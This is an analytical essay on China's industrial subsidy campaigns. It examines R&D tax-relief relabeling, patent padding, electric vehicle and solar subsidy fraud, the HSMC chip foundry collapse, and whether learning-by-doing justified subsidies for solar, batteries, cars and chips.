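König and colleagues emphasize that subsidies can draw the wrong firms into research. A company far behind the best in its industry usually gains more from copying than from original research, so a subsidy that pushes it into research can slow its progress even if none of its reported research spending is relabeled from other expenses. In their simulations, moderate research subsidies speed up productivity growth and very large ones slow it down. Their summary for general readers, *Innovation versus imitation* (2022),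 concludes that more research spending is neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain China's growth, and that reducing the distortions between firms would do more.

### Patents as proof

Patents are the easiest research result to count, but they are a weak check on reported research spending because the tax cut rewards them too. Under the 2016 rules, an applicant must own intellectual property behind its main products, but it may have bought the rights or received them as a gift, so a firm that has invented nothing can meet the condition. Patent padding is the practice of filing or acquiring patents to meet a target rather than to protect an invention. Chinese researchers call it strategic innovation, as opposed to substantive innovation.

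Relabeling raises reported research spending without adding patents, and padding adds patents without adding research, so both weaken the link between research spending and patents. The link is weak in China. Hu and Jefferson, as summarised by König and colleagues, found that when a Chinese firm did 10 per cent more research, it obtained about 3 per cent more patents. Similar studies of American and European firms found 6 to 10 per cent more patents for the same increase. But Hu and Jefferson's data cover 1995 to 2001, before most of the present subsidies existed, so subsidies can hardly be the whole explanation. Dang and Motohashi found a similar result for 1998 to 2012.

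Patents still provide some evidence that the research was real, however. König and colleagues matched about 123,000 manufacturers with Chinese patent office records and counted only invention patents, which an examiner checks for novelty. About 14,500 of the firms had obtained at least one that they applied for between 2007 and 2012, and nearly all of these patents belonged to firms that reported research. Firms with both research and patents also raised their productivity faster than firms with research alone, and the difference was largest among the firms that were already the most productive. That difference should have been hard to see if padding had filled the records with empty invention patents. Other kinds of patent, which go through less examination, are easier to pad, and these figures leave them out.

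A firm that reports research for years without obtaining an invention patent may be relabeling other spending as research. It may also have had bad luck, or have improved a process it prefers to keep secret. The lack of a patent is therefore a reasonable cause for an audit but a poor reason to refuse a claim.

### The same problem in Britain

Britain's experience suggests that China's institutions are not the main cause. Britain gives companies tax relief in proportion to their research spending, with no threshold comparable to China's. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, audits a random sample of claims to estimate how much relief went to claims that broke the rules. It first put the loss for 2020–21 at £336 million, then raised the estimate to £1.1 billion after random audits (Money Age, *HMRC reports £1.1bn in tax relief error and fraud estimates*). About half of all claims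 contained some breach, according to the blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (haskelecon, 2026).

| Tax year | Share of relief lost to error and fraud | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.1 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | 5.3% | Projection for each year, not yet audited |

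The figures for 2021–22 and 2022–23 come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the later ones from HMRC's accounts of July 2026. Nobody audited claims systematically before 2020–21. Tax Policy Associates (2024), a think tank, assumed that losses rose in a straight line from zero in 2013–14 and estimated a total of up to £10 billion, which depends heavily on that assumption.

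In Britain, small firms caused most of the trouble. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* reports that ineligible claims, fraudulent or not, made up 24.4 per cent of the tax relief in the small-company scheme. The Chinese figure of 24.2 per cent is similar only by coincidence, since it is a model's estimate of relabeled spending among large firms. TaxWatch blames part of the British problem on lightly regulated advisers who used hard-sell tactics and took a percentage of each claim, which gave them a reason to make claims as large as possible.

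The fall in the error rate after 2021–22 is probably the most useful part of the British record. HMRC put many more staff on checking claims, and in 2023 the government began to require companies to claim online and supply more information about their research. HMRC credits these changes for the fall. Part of the latest drop may reflect a new way of estimating errors by large businesses, but the rate among small firms also fell in 2023–24, to 11.1 per cent. Britain's public auditor still qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts because of the remaining losses.

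### Why a threshold can beat a tax credit

Economists usually dislike thresholds because they give a firm just below one a strong incentive to spend slightly more, but give none to a firm far below or already above it. A plain tax credit, which pays a percentage of each extra yuan of research, looks more sensible. Chen, Liu and colleagues used their model to compare thresholds with a credit like the American one, which pays 20 per cent of research spending above a firm's usual level, or 15 per cent after tax.

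Suppose a firm normally does 100 million yuan of research and the credit persuades it to do 102 million. If it reports honestly, the government pays 15 per cent of the extra 2 million, or 300,000 yuan. If relabeled costs make up 24 per cent of what it reports, it reports about 134 million, and the government pays 15 per cent of the extra 34 million, or 5.1 million yuan, for the same 2 million of new research. Every relabeled yuan earns the credit, including those the firm reports on top of research it would have done anyway.

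The full simulation leads to the same conclusion. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured each scheme's cost in lost tax relative to the real research it added. This ratio was 0.15 for a credit without relabeling and about 2.5 for the Chinese threshold. When firms relabeled 24 per cent under the credit, its ratio rose to 4.13, making it more expensive than the threshold. The two schemes cost the same when firms relabeled 13.85 per cent under the credit.

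This result depends on an assumption about enforcement. Under a threshold, officials check only the firms that apply for certification, so each applicant faces a serious audit. Under a credit, they must spread the same effort over every firm that reports research, so relabeling becomes safer. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose a lower risk of punishment to reproduce the 24 per cent, rather than observing a Chinese tax credit with weak checks. When they kept the risk they had estimated from the threshold scheme, firms did not relabel under the credit at all, and the credit performed much better than the threshold. A government that can check claims thoroughly should therefore prefer the credit, and Britain's falling error rate suggests that enforcement can improve within a few years.

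In the simulations, a larger tax cut or a lower threshold brought in less productive firms with fewer good projects, and these firms relabeled more. For large firms, a stricter scheme with a 6 per cent threshold and a 17 per cent tax rate would have added about as much real research as the actual one, with less lost tax revenue.

China's scheme does concentrate its checks. Since 2008 the finance and tax authorities have had to approve certifications alongside science officials. The 2016 rules provide for random inspections, and the tax office can reclaim the tax savings of a firm that turns out not to qualify. The initial audit of each applicant's research spending is a weaker check, because the official guidelines, the *高新技术企业认定管理工作指引*, let the applicant choose the auditor. Yunnan's 2026 plan for simplifying applications, *云南省科技型企业创新政策扶持（以高新技术企业为例）“一件事”工作方案*, also has the provincial tax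 bureau check an applicant's research ratio for the past three years against its tax returns. This should catch a firm that gives the science office one figure and the tax office another, but a firm that moves the same 3 million yuan of office costs into the research line of both documents will pass the tax bureau's check.

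## How did outright fraud work, and how was it found?

In the outright frauds of China's subsidy campaigns, the thing the state paid for did not exist or was much less than the firm claimed. This differs from relabeling office costs as research, where the firm has at least spent the money on something. An inspector could often have discovered the fraud by going to look, yet several schemes ran for a year or more before anyone stopped them.

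### Buses that existed on paper

China's central government paid manufacturers a fixed amount for each electric vehicle. The *2016年新能源汽车推广应用补助标准* (2015), the table of rates for 2016, offered 25,000 to 55,000 yuan for a battery car, depending on its range, and up to 500,000 yuan for a battery bus 10 to 12 metres long. The scheme had notches like those in the research tax cut, so increasing a car's range from 249 to 250 kilometres raised the subsidy from 45,000 to 55,000 yuan.

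Buses were a better target for fraud than cars because a false claim for one bus could bring in as much money as false claims for nine cars and was easier to hide. Industry consultant John Zeng said car sales are easier to track because drivers register their vehicles (McDonald, 2016, *China's electric vehicle industry shaken by scandal*).

Sales of electric and hybrid vehicles more than quadrupled in 2015. Early in 2016, the Finance Ministry began to investigate 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles. That September it named five bus makers. They had collected 1.01 billion yuan in 2015 for 3,547 vehicles that were unfinished or unsold, according to China Daily's *Top 10 game-changing auto industry events in 2016* (2017). That is about 285,000 yuan per vehicle.

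Suzhou Gemsea's fraud was the most extensive. The ministry said the company had fabricated virtually its whole electric vehicle business, forging sales as well as the vehicles' certificates and licences (Fortune, *China Punishes 5 Auto Firms for Green Car Subsidy Violations*, 2016). IndustryWeek's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe* (2016) reports that Gemsea received 261.6 million yuan for 1,131 vehicles. The other four companies, King Long United (which sells buses under the Higer name), Shenzhen Wuzhoulong, Chery Wanda and Shaolin, claimed subsidies for vehicles they had not finished building. Their false claims may have been partly about when the vehicles were finished, since the government planned to phase out the payments and makers had a reason to record buses early.

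The amounts differ between reports. *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (Pan, 2017) gives 489.4 million yuan for all five makers, although King Long United alone received 520 million. The lower figure is almost exactly the 1.01 billion total minus King Long United's share, so it probably covers only the other four.

Gemsea lost its production licence and had to return the money. The other four had to repay what they had wrongly received and pay a fine of 50 per cent on top. A fine of that size is a weak deterrent. A maker that claimed 100 million yuan for buses it never built would gain 100 million if nobody noticed and lose 50 million if the ministry caught it. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, its expected gain would still be 25 million, and the fine alone would make cheating unprofitable on average only if that chance exceeded two thirds.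 The five makers also lost access to later subsidies, which probably hurt more.

The next cases involved real vehicles with false specifications. In October 2016 the ministry punished Lifan and Chongqing Hengtong Bus for fitting batteries with less capacity than they had declared. Fortune's *Why China is Punishing These Electric Carmakers* (2016) reports that the two cases involved a combined 320 million yuan in subsidies. Lifan's share was 114 million yuan for 2,395 vehicles. Hengtong's case covered 1,176 vehicles from 2013 to 2015, and the company paid a fine of 62 million yuan. A smaller battery is cheaper to make, and because the subsidy depended on range, overstating the battery's capacity could also qualify a vehicle for a higher subsidy band.

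The state newspaper Securities Daily published a list of 20 companies, beyond those the ministry had named, that were said to have broken the rules. They included Nissan, Hyundai, Geely and a BYD subsidiary. The list is evidence that these companies were suspected, but it does not prove fraud. According to Fortune's *China Said to Accuse Nissan and Hyundai* (2016), a BYD spokeswoman said the company had received no official notice and did not know where the list came from.

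### Did anyone drive it?

The 2016 investigators also found vehicles that stood idle once the maker had received the subsidy. National auditors looked into this more closely. Wang (2017), in *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b*, reports that of 35,500 vehicles bought by 16 companies, 2,200 had stood unused for at least a year and 17,200 were covering less than 3,000 kilometres a year, which a working city bus can cover in about a month. In another group of 6,801 vehicles, 3,511 were electric buses whose subsidies exceeded 70 per cent of the sale price. With a subsidy that large, a fleet company friendly with the maker could buy a bus for very little, park it and share the proceeds, and all the paperwork would be genuine.

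To deter subsidy claims for idle vehicles, China requires a vehicle to be driven a set distance before it qualifies. A forged sale cannot meet this requirement, and an idle bus can meet it only if somebody drives it. The rule makes cheating more expensive but not impossible. If the distance were 20,000 kilometres and driving cost 1 yuan per kilometre, a cheat would pay 20,000 yuan to collect a bus subsidy that might be ten times as large. Cheating would hardly be worthwhile for a car subsidy of 25,000 yuan. The rule also does nothing about undersized batteries, since a car with a short range can still be driven the required distance.

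Because vehicles take time to build up mileage, the government settles the final subsidy years after the sale, though it may pay part in advance. In its *重庆市财政局关于提前下达2024年节能减排中央补助资金预算的通知* (2023), the Chongqing Municipal Finance Bureau passed on 895.7 million yuan for vehicles, partly to settle claims from 2021 and earlier. It also told two truck makers, Qingling Motors and SAIC Hongyan, to return money. It accused neither of wrongdoing; their advances had exceeded their final entitlement.

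In June 2025 the industry ministry published an audit of the remaining claims for vehicles sold from 2016 to 2020. It disqualified 21,725 vehicles, worth 864.9 million yuan in subsidies, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Chery accounted for 7,663 of the vehicles and BYD for 4,973, together 58 per cent of the total. The disqualified subsidies were close to the 1.01 billion yuan of 2016, but the average claim was about 40,000 yuan, roughly the subsidy on a car, whereas the fraudulent claims of 2015 averaged seven times as much.

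The reasons for disqualification differed even more. Carsifu's *Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars* (2025) reports that only 19 of Chery's vehicles failed the mileage test, while 7,643 lacked certificates. Chery denied that its claims were improper. It said it had told the authorities that it had not collected certificates for the final sales, which by then were more than five years old, and that officials had advised it to submit the vehicles anyway and let the ministry decide. It also said it had received no advance payment on these claims and so had nothing to repay. BYD did not respond to requests for comment. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, notes that the government accused neither company of fraud.

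Chery's account is plausible, because a company that meant to deceive would be unlikely to report its own missing paperwork. But Chery is defending itself, and without a sales certificate it is unclear whether a customer bought the car. The audit shows that the claims were ineligible. To call them fraudulent, the ministry would have needed evidence like that it had against Gemsea, such as a forged licence for a bus that no one had built.

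### A chip foundry without chips

The Wuhan foundry that closed in 2021 was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC. Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* retells an investigation by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, based on company documents and interviews with former staff and contractors. The government of Wuhan's Dongxihu district founded HSMC with a private Beijing company in November 2017. The district put in 200 million yuan for a 10 per cent stake. The private partner promised 1.8 billion yuan for the other 90 per cent but never paid it.

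The man behind the private company called himself Cao Shan and claimed to be a vice-president of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. According to 36Kr, his real name was Bao Enbao, he had borrowed the name of his family's driver, and he had only finished primary school. In 2019 he and his partners hired as chief executive Chiang Shang-yi, a former TSMC executive whose reputation helped attract experienced engineers. They also bought a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch firm ASML. The district government boasted that it was the only machine in China able to make 7-nanometre chips. Caixin's journalists found that it was suited only to the older 14-nanometre generation, and an industry source told them that a state-backed rival already had about ten of the same model.

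HSMC had real engineers and a real machine, so to a visiting official it would have looked like a young chip company. Only someone who knew the industry would have asked what was missing. The analyst Gu Wenjun, quoted by the Chinese technology news site TechNode, said that making chips takes at least two such machines and nearly 100 other pieces of equipment. HSMC had given the building work to a contractor that had never built a chip plant. It also mortgaged the unused ASML machine for about 580 million yuan in January 2020, without telling Chiang.

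The scheme collapsed over unpaid wages. Work on the site had stopped by December 2019, and in January 2020 construction workers stormed the district government's offices to demand 50 million yuan. Chiang resigned in June and later called his time there a nightmare. On 30 July the district admitted a "huge funding gap" in a routine economic report, which it deleted after local media covered the admission. The district took over the company that November, and HSMC shut down the next year.

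The 128 billion yuan that newspapers often cite for HSMC was the planned investment. Wuhan's planning commission recorded 15.3 billion invested by the end of 2019, about 12 per cent of the plan. Even that figure is doubtful, because the district contributed about 8.2 billion and it is unclear where the other 7 billion came from. 36Kr calculated from the recorded investment, loans and known costs that HSMC should have had 12.4 billion yuan left in July 2020, but it had little more than 10 million.

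Some of the money may have gone to people close to the managers. For example, a training firm run by the chairwoman's brother sold technical documents to HSMC. Gu suspects that HSMC never received as much as it claimed. If 36Kr's figures are right, known costs came to only about 3 or 4 billion yuan, mostly for construction and salaries. Public money did disappear in Wuhan, but the amount could be far below 15 billion yuan.

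The collapse did not lead to clear accountability. Gan reports that the man known as Cao, who had left the management in May 2019, was said to still be running a dozen other chip projects.

### A false chip and a bribery charge

HSMC's backers could have learned from an earlier case. In 2003 Chen Jin, dean of microelectronics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, unveiled the Hanxin, a digital signal processor (a chip that handles sound and similar signals) that he presented as China's own design. Three more versions, state money and official praise followed. The first Hanxin was a Motorola chip with its markings sanded off. The object shown at the launch was a painted piece of metal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China*.

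Chen's fraud came to light through a tip-off and an online exposé, not through any test that the funders ordered. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* traces the collapse to a tip-off to officials in December 2005. On 17 January 2006 one of Chen's assistants, apparently afraid of being blamed too, posted the exposé. Experts then took two months to confirm that the work was false. In May the university announced that the chips were fake and dismissed Chen, according to China Daily's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006). The central government barred Chen from state research projects and sought its money back, although the South China Morning Post notes that it did not say how much. In an AFP report on SpaceDaily a few days later, a Shanghai spokesman said he had no information about any criminal investigation.

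Corruption at the Big Fund, the national chip fund, was a different kind of offence. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of the fund's head and the chief executive of the company that manages its investments. Lim reports that prosecutors indicted the chief executive for bribery in March 2024. A manager who takes a bribe to choose one chip company over another may still choose one that makes chips, and inspecting its factory would then reveal nothing wrong. Capital is misallocated because the bribe, rather than the firm's quality, decides who gets it, and investigators can detect this only by tracing the manager's own money.

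### Half the price of a solar plant

The Golden Sun programme of 2009 covered a share of the cost of solar plants. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Golden Sun Programme*, gives the share as 50 per cent for plants connected to the grid and 70 per cent for the rest, with a limit of 20 megawatts per province. Developers could therefore gain by overstating their costs. If a grid-connected plant costs 60 million yuan, the state owes 30 million. If the developer reports 80 million, the state pays 40 million, and the developer's own share falls from 30 million to 20 million.

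In *Fraud Plagues Major Solar Subsidy Program in China, Investigation Suggests*, Yuan cites an industry insider who said a relatively high proportion of firms did this. Developers were supposed to buy panels through open bidding, but many made panels themselves and ran sham auctions. Zhang Fusheng, a marketing manager at one small manufacturer, said that if a competitor's panels won, "all our efforts have been wasted". An invoice is good evidence of a price when the buyer and seller want different prices, but a firm that is in effect selling to itself can put any price it likes on the invoice.

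Some plants also used defective panels, including panels that foreign customers had returned. Zhang calculated that a project would take 21 years to pay for itself without the subsidy and 10.5 years with it, without allowing for bad weather. A small firm that expected to lose money on the electricity had a strong incentive to spend less on panels, especially because the programme subsidised construction, not output.

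Yuan's investigation shows how the cheating worked, but not how common it was. A Finance Ministry official promised to prosecute anyone who committed fraud, and participants expected thorough inspections. Chinascope's *Energy Audit Found Mishandling of Project Funding Totalling 270 Million Yuan* summarises the auditors' review of 1,139 energy-saving projects launched in 2010 and 2011. The summary does not mention Golden Sun, so the 270 million yuan does not measure solar fraud.

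The government later moved from subsidising solar capacity to subsidising performance, according to pv magazine's report of a March 2013 conference talk by Wang Sicheng, of a research institute under the NDRC. When the subsidy is paid for each unit of electricity, a firm gains nothing by inflating its construction bill and earns less if its panels are defective. This ties the subsidy to use, as the mileage rule does for buses. But the firm must find the money to build and then wait for its return, which favours firms that are already rich. A government that subsidises AI data centres has a similar choice between paying for installed chips and paying for chips in use.

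### Why some frauds were easier to find

Frauds were easiest to prove when an independent record could contradict the claim. Investigators can check a car sale against the owner's registration. Fewer people would notice if a bus sold to a fleet didn't exist, but an investigator can still ask to see it, which is how the ministry could check 401,000 vehicles in eight months. An undersized battery takes more work to prove, because someone has to test it. Golden Sun's inflated costs were harder still, because the panels had been installed and only their price was in doubt.

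Research is harder to check than any of these. Most officials could not have told a Motorola chip from a Chinese one, and the people who could either worked for Chen or had no reason to look. AI safety research would be hard to check too, because it has no simple measure like an odometer reading.

Whether fraud is exposed also depends on who does the checking. The Finance Ministry had little to lose by exposing a bus maker in Suzhou, but Dongxihu's government had promoted HSMC as a star project and owned part of it, so exposing HSMC meant exposing itself. An investor told 36Kr that when local governments discover fraud, they accept the losses and stop talking about it. In the 2025 vehicle audit, the ministry compiled findings from local governments, which benefit from the jobs and taxes that carmakers bring. After the 2016 scandal, the cabinet told local authorities to stop finance officials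 from helping carmakers obtain improper subsidies, which suggests that some had done so.

Known fraud is therefore a lower bound, because it includes only the schemes that somebody examined, understood and was willing to publicise. The five electric vehicle makers in the cases published in 2016 had taken about 1 billion yuan. By March 2017 the government had recovered 2.3 billion, and Pan reports an estimate of 10 billion for all the fraud. Subsidies from 2009 to 2015 totalled 33.4 billion, so the share lost to fraud could be 3 per cent or 30 per cent, depending on which figure is used. Pan does not explain how the 10 billion was estimated, and it would be too high if it counted idle vehicles and missing papers as fraud.

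The lower bound includes only proven deception. It excludes the 864.9 million yuan from the 2025 audit because most of Chery's share involves missing certificates. Bankrupt projects do not automatically belong in it either. Dekema, a chip company that the Nanjing government backed, went bankrupt in July 2020, leaving two unfinished buildings and no wafers. TechNode describes it alongside HSMC, but the company said it went bankrupt because it could not raise more money. Chip plants need years of steady funding, and a company can run out of money without having deceived anyone.

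## Why did solar panels and electric cars succeed anyway?

China's solar and electric car industries now lead the world, even though some carmakers and solar developers cheated and much of the subsidies obtained honestly went to weak firms. Solar panel prices fell 91 per cent between 2004 and 2019, by which time Chinese firms made 63 per cent of the world's panels, according to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery cars, 38 per cent more than Tesla, and its exports passed one million for the first time.

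Defenders of the campaigns argue that the waste was necessary for this success. Making a new product cheaply takes practice, which can mean selling at a loss for years. Nobody can tell at the start which firms will learn fastest, so a government has to back many and accept that most will fail. The losses come early, while the gains come later and go largely to customers and other firms, so studies of subsidised firms' productivity would miss much of the benefit. Wang similarly argues that the system wastes capital on individual companies but builds world-leading industries quickly.

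This defence works only if the subsidies caused costs to fall and a less wasteful campaign could not have done as well. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

### Costs fall with experience

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aircraft fell as manufacturers built more of them. Economists call this learning by doing, meaning that unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. The standard formula is

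C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where x is the number of units the firm has made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. The learning rate is the share by which cost drops each time x doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b).

With a learning rate of 9.2 per cent, b is about 0.14. If the first unit costs 100 yuan, the second costs 90.8, the fourth 82.4, the eighth 74.9 and the 1,024th about 38. Suppose an established foreign rival sells at a constant 75 yuan. A newcomer that matches this price loses 68 yuan in total on its first seven units and then starts to profit, making 19 yuan on the 64th. If someone judged the newcomer after its fourth unit, when its costs were still 10 per cent above its price, it would look like a poor use of the subsidy.

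Learning alone does not justify a subsidy, because a firm that expects to reach its 64th unit could borrow to cover the early losses. The case for public money is that others get much of the benefit from a firm's learning. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that CATL, China's leading battery maker, captures only 22 per cent of the gains from its own learning. Carmakers and their customers get some of the rest, so without a subsidy a battery maker would produce less than is worthwhile for society.

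IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* reports that, since 1998, battery prices have dropped by an average of 19 per cent each time the world's cumulative output doubled. This does not prove that learning from production lowered prices. Cheaper batteries also sell better, so lower prices could have caused some of the extra output, and battery chemistry improved over the same years.

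Barwick and colleagues tried to separate these causes with sales data from 13 countries for 2013 to 2020. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers inferred them from car prices, using a model of how carmakers and their suppliers set prices. They then used government subsidies for car buyers to find differences in suppliers' experience that didn't come from differences in efficiency. Suppliers made more batteries, and so gained experience faster, if their customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies.

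They first estimated a learning rate of 7.5 per cent and later revised it to 9.2 per cent, which is still less than half the raw 19 per cent, though the raw rate is measured against world output and theirs against each supplier's own. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, reports that learning explains 42 per cent of the fall in battery costs and industry-wide technical progress another 34 per cent.

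Learning also made the subsidies more effective. According to the same summary, subsidies without learning would have raised electric car sales in the 13 countries by 28 per cent, and learning without subsidies by 95 per cent. Together they raised sales by 204 per cent, because subsidised sales made later batteries cheaper, which raised sales further.

Protection from foreign competition also played a part. From January 2016 to June 2019, China paid purchase subsidies only for cars with batteries from approved domestic makers. BYD and CATL grew much faster than their Japanese and Korean rivals, but Chinese buyers paid more for their cars, and other countries lost an estimated $7.64 billion. The policy worked for China because its battery makers still had a lot to learn. Researchers estimate that if the government had introduced it in 2021, Chinese buyers would have lost more than the battery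 makers gained.

### What the solar subsidies added

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found 78 city subsidy policies in the text of Chinese solar regulations. Of 358 cities, 43 had adopted at least one by 2020. The researchers grouped these cities by the year their subsidies began and compared each group with a weighted average of cities that never offered subsidies, choosing the weights so that both had followed the same path beforehand. They treated any gap that opened afterwards as the effect of the subsidies. This method can mislead if officials introduced subsidies when they saw that local firms were about to grow quickly.

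Solar firms in the subsidised cities filed 64 per cent more patents, or about 21.5 a year in an average city instead of 13.1. The number of solar firms rose by about a fifth, and revenue and exports also rose. The effects lasted at least 13 years. Subsidies for making panels had much larger effects than subsidies for installing them, whose effect on patents and revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. Cities that also paid for research saw the largest gains.

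The result held when the researchers allowed for patent padding by weighting each patent by how often later patents around the world cited it. The subsidies had no clear effect on design patents, the least valuable kind. Subsidies probably encouraged real invention in cars as well. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, found that a 10 per cent increase in financial incentives for carmakers and battery makers led to about 4 per cent more innovation in electric vehicles.

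One city's gain could be another's loss, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of the whole industry, in which firms can take business from each other and learn from each other. In the model, panel prices fell by 50 per cent between 2006 and 2020 with local subsidies, and would have fallen by 25 per cent without them. The subsidies also account for 45 per cent of the growth in innovation and 38 per cent of the growth in revenue.

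The researchers estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 counting the value of lower carbon emissions. The $1.65 is extra revenue for energy manufacturers, which is worth less to the country than the same amount of profit because part of it pays for labor and materials that other industries could have used.

Their model also gives reason to doubt that the waste was necessary. Spreading the same budget evenly over all 358 cities would have made almost no difference. But with the same total budget and a research subsidy of about 75 per cent in every city, consumers would have gained 52 per cent from cheaper energy instead of 12 per cent. No city ever subsidised research without also subsidising production, so this estimate goes well beyond anything the researchers observed. The gain falls to 27 per cent if knowledge spreads between firms half as easily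 as they assumed. A 75 per cent research subsidy would also strongly tempt firms to relabel ordinary costs as research.

### The same methods, and poor returns

China's shipbuilding campaign shows that subsidies can raise market share without being worth their cost. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates that support from 2006 to 2013 cost 624 billion yuan. It raised China's share of the world market by more than 40 per cent, but 70 per cent of the expansion was business taken from Japan and South Korea. Chinese shipbuilders gained about 18 yuan in lifetime profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy.

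Most of the waste came from subsidies for opening new shipyards, such as cheap land. These made up 431 billion of the 624 billion yuan and attracted small, inefficient firms. Subsidies for production and investment favoured larger and better yards, and brought in 153 yuan of extra revenue for every 100 yuan spent. That is close to the solar figure of 165, so the two industries seem more different than they are partly because the comparison uses profit for one and revenue for the other.

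Solar firms produced more when other solar firms nearby innovated, even after accounting for their own patents. In shipbuilding, by contrast, Barwick and colleagues found no evidence of learning across the industry, so a subsidy to one yard did little for the others. Shipping customers benefited because the extra ships cut freight rates by about 6 per cent, which the researchers estimate raised China's trade by 5 per cent. Returns improved once the government stopped new firms from entering and concentrated support on a list of approved yards, although the list favoured state-owned yards over some of the most efficient ones.

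### Did it take 500 carmakers?

Subsidies for new firms look wasteful in shipbuilding, but the case for the electric car campaign depends on them. Wang counts about 500 electric vehicle ventures formed between 2015 and 2019, of which roughly 400 closed once subsidies began to shrink and competition intensified in 2020. If each venture has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a world-class firm and officials cannot tell which one will, backing 10 gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, while backing 100 gives an 87 per cent chance. The campaign would succeed if it produced one such firm, even though almost all of the 100 ventures would fail.

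The count of 500 overstates how many firms really tried to make cars. Bloomberg's *Shakeout looms for China's electric car market* (2019) reports 486 manufacturers in March 2019, more than three times the number two years earlier. Bloomberg's later report, *China's Electric Vehicle Bubble Is Starting to Deflate*, compares roughly 500 registered makers in 2019 with about a hundred that were producing cars. A company can register without ever building a car, and when such a company closes, nobody learns anything about making cars. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in The Truth About Cars' *The More You Know* (2018) that collecting government support could be a reasonable business in itself.

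BYD, the biggest winner, doesn't fit the argument well either, because it was selling electric cars before the 2015 boom began. The new firms may have mattered more as competitors than as potential winners. Wang argues that years of price cutting at home left the survivors with costs low enough to compete abroad. Xing, Liu and Zhang also credit intense competition among many firms, along with learning, a dense supplier network and government support. This explanation is plausible, but the battery study does not measure what the failed carmakers contributed, so nobody can say whether 100 entrants would have done as well as 500.

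### Price wars

Competition that makes products cheap can leave almost nobody with a profit. About 50 carmakers now sell 129 electric and hybrid brands in China. The consultancy AlixPartners expects 10 of the brands to be profitable by 2030, or 15 in an optimistic scenario, according to the South China Morning Post. The Standard's *Only 15 electric vehicle brands in China will survive by 2030* reports that AlixPartners also expects the weaker brands to close more slowly than they would elsewhere, because local governments may keep supporting them to protect jobs and suppliers. Solar firms are in a worse position. Sorensen writes in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that China is on course to make five to eight times as many panels as it is expected to need at home, and that many solar companies are failing.

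Chinese officials call this "involution", a term anthropologists first used for farming that absorbs more and more labour without producing more per person. The government has campaigned against it since 2025. Industries have signed pledges of restraint, officials have brokered a few mergers, and legislators have drafted a ban on selling below cost. Wang judges that the campaign has achieved little so far, partly because low prices help spread technology that Beijing wants people to use.

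In September 2026 the NDRC and the market regulator gave officials more specific guidance on how to work out whether a manufacturer is selling below cost (Xinhua, *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products*, 2026). Officials should use the firm's own cost where they can, and otherwise the industry average less a margin. Regulators also warned carmakers against aggressive pricing abroad (Ruberry, *Beijing warns automakers against overseas price wars*, 2026). In October four government departments called in more than 30 carmakers and urged them to resist "irrational competition" (Xinhua, *China urges automakers to resist irrational competition, ensure product safety*, 2026).

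A price floor can interfere with both learning and selection. The newcomer in the learning example sold at 75 yuan while its fourth unit cost 82.4, so a strict ban on selling below cost would have stopped it before it caught up. The fallback to average cost could also protect weak firms. If the average firm spends 80 yuan making a product and the best spends 60, a floor 10 per cent below the average is 72 yuan, so the best firm could not sell at 65 even though it would make a profit at that price.

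Boullenois and colleagues argue that the official response does not go far enough, since Beijing still encourages firms in crowded industries to upgrade and win market share instead of cutting capacity. They point to falling profits, weaker private investment and slower growth in research spending in key sectors. The slowdown in research spending matters most for the defence of the campaigns, because firms that compete only on price may stop funding the research that made the product cheap.

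### Why chips are harder

Chinese solar panel and battery firms were catching up with technology that others had already shown to work, and they could get the equipment to make it. In chipmaking, the leading technology keeps advancing. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker and an early recipient of Big Fund money, makes its most advanced chips with 7-nanometre-class technology. The leading foreign producers have since moved on to 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, with each generation fitting more circuits onto a chip. Experience with an older generation only partly carries over to the next.

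Foreign governments also control access to chipmaking equipment. Export controls have kept ASML, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, from shipping them to China. Without these machines, a chipmaker has to print each of the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The controls also slow learning, because a factory that cannot expand gains experience more slowly. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited factory space as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them.

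Advanced chips also have few buyers. A household can try a cheap panel, but a chip designer has to tailor its design to one factory's process, so switching to an unproven supplier is expensive. Strong domestic sales are therefore weaker evidence that a product is competitive than they would be for cars. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. But 90.8 per cent of its revenue came from China, where US controls limit what customers can buy from abroad.

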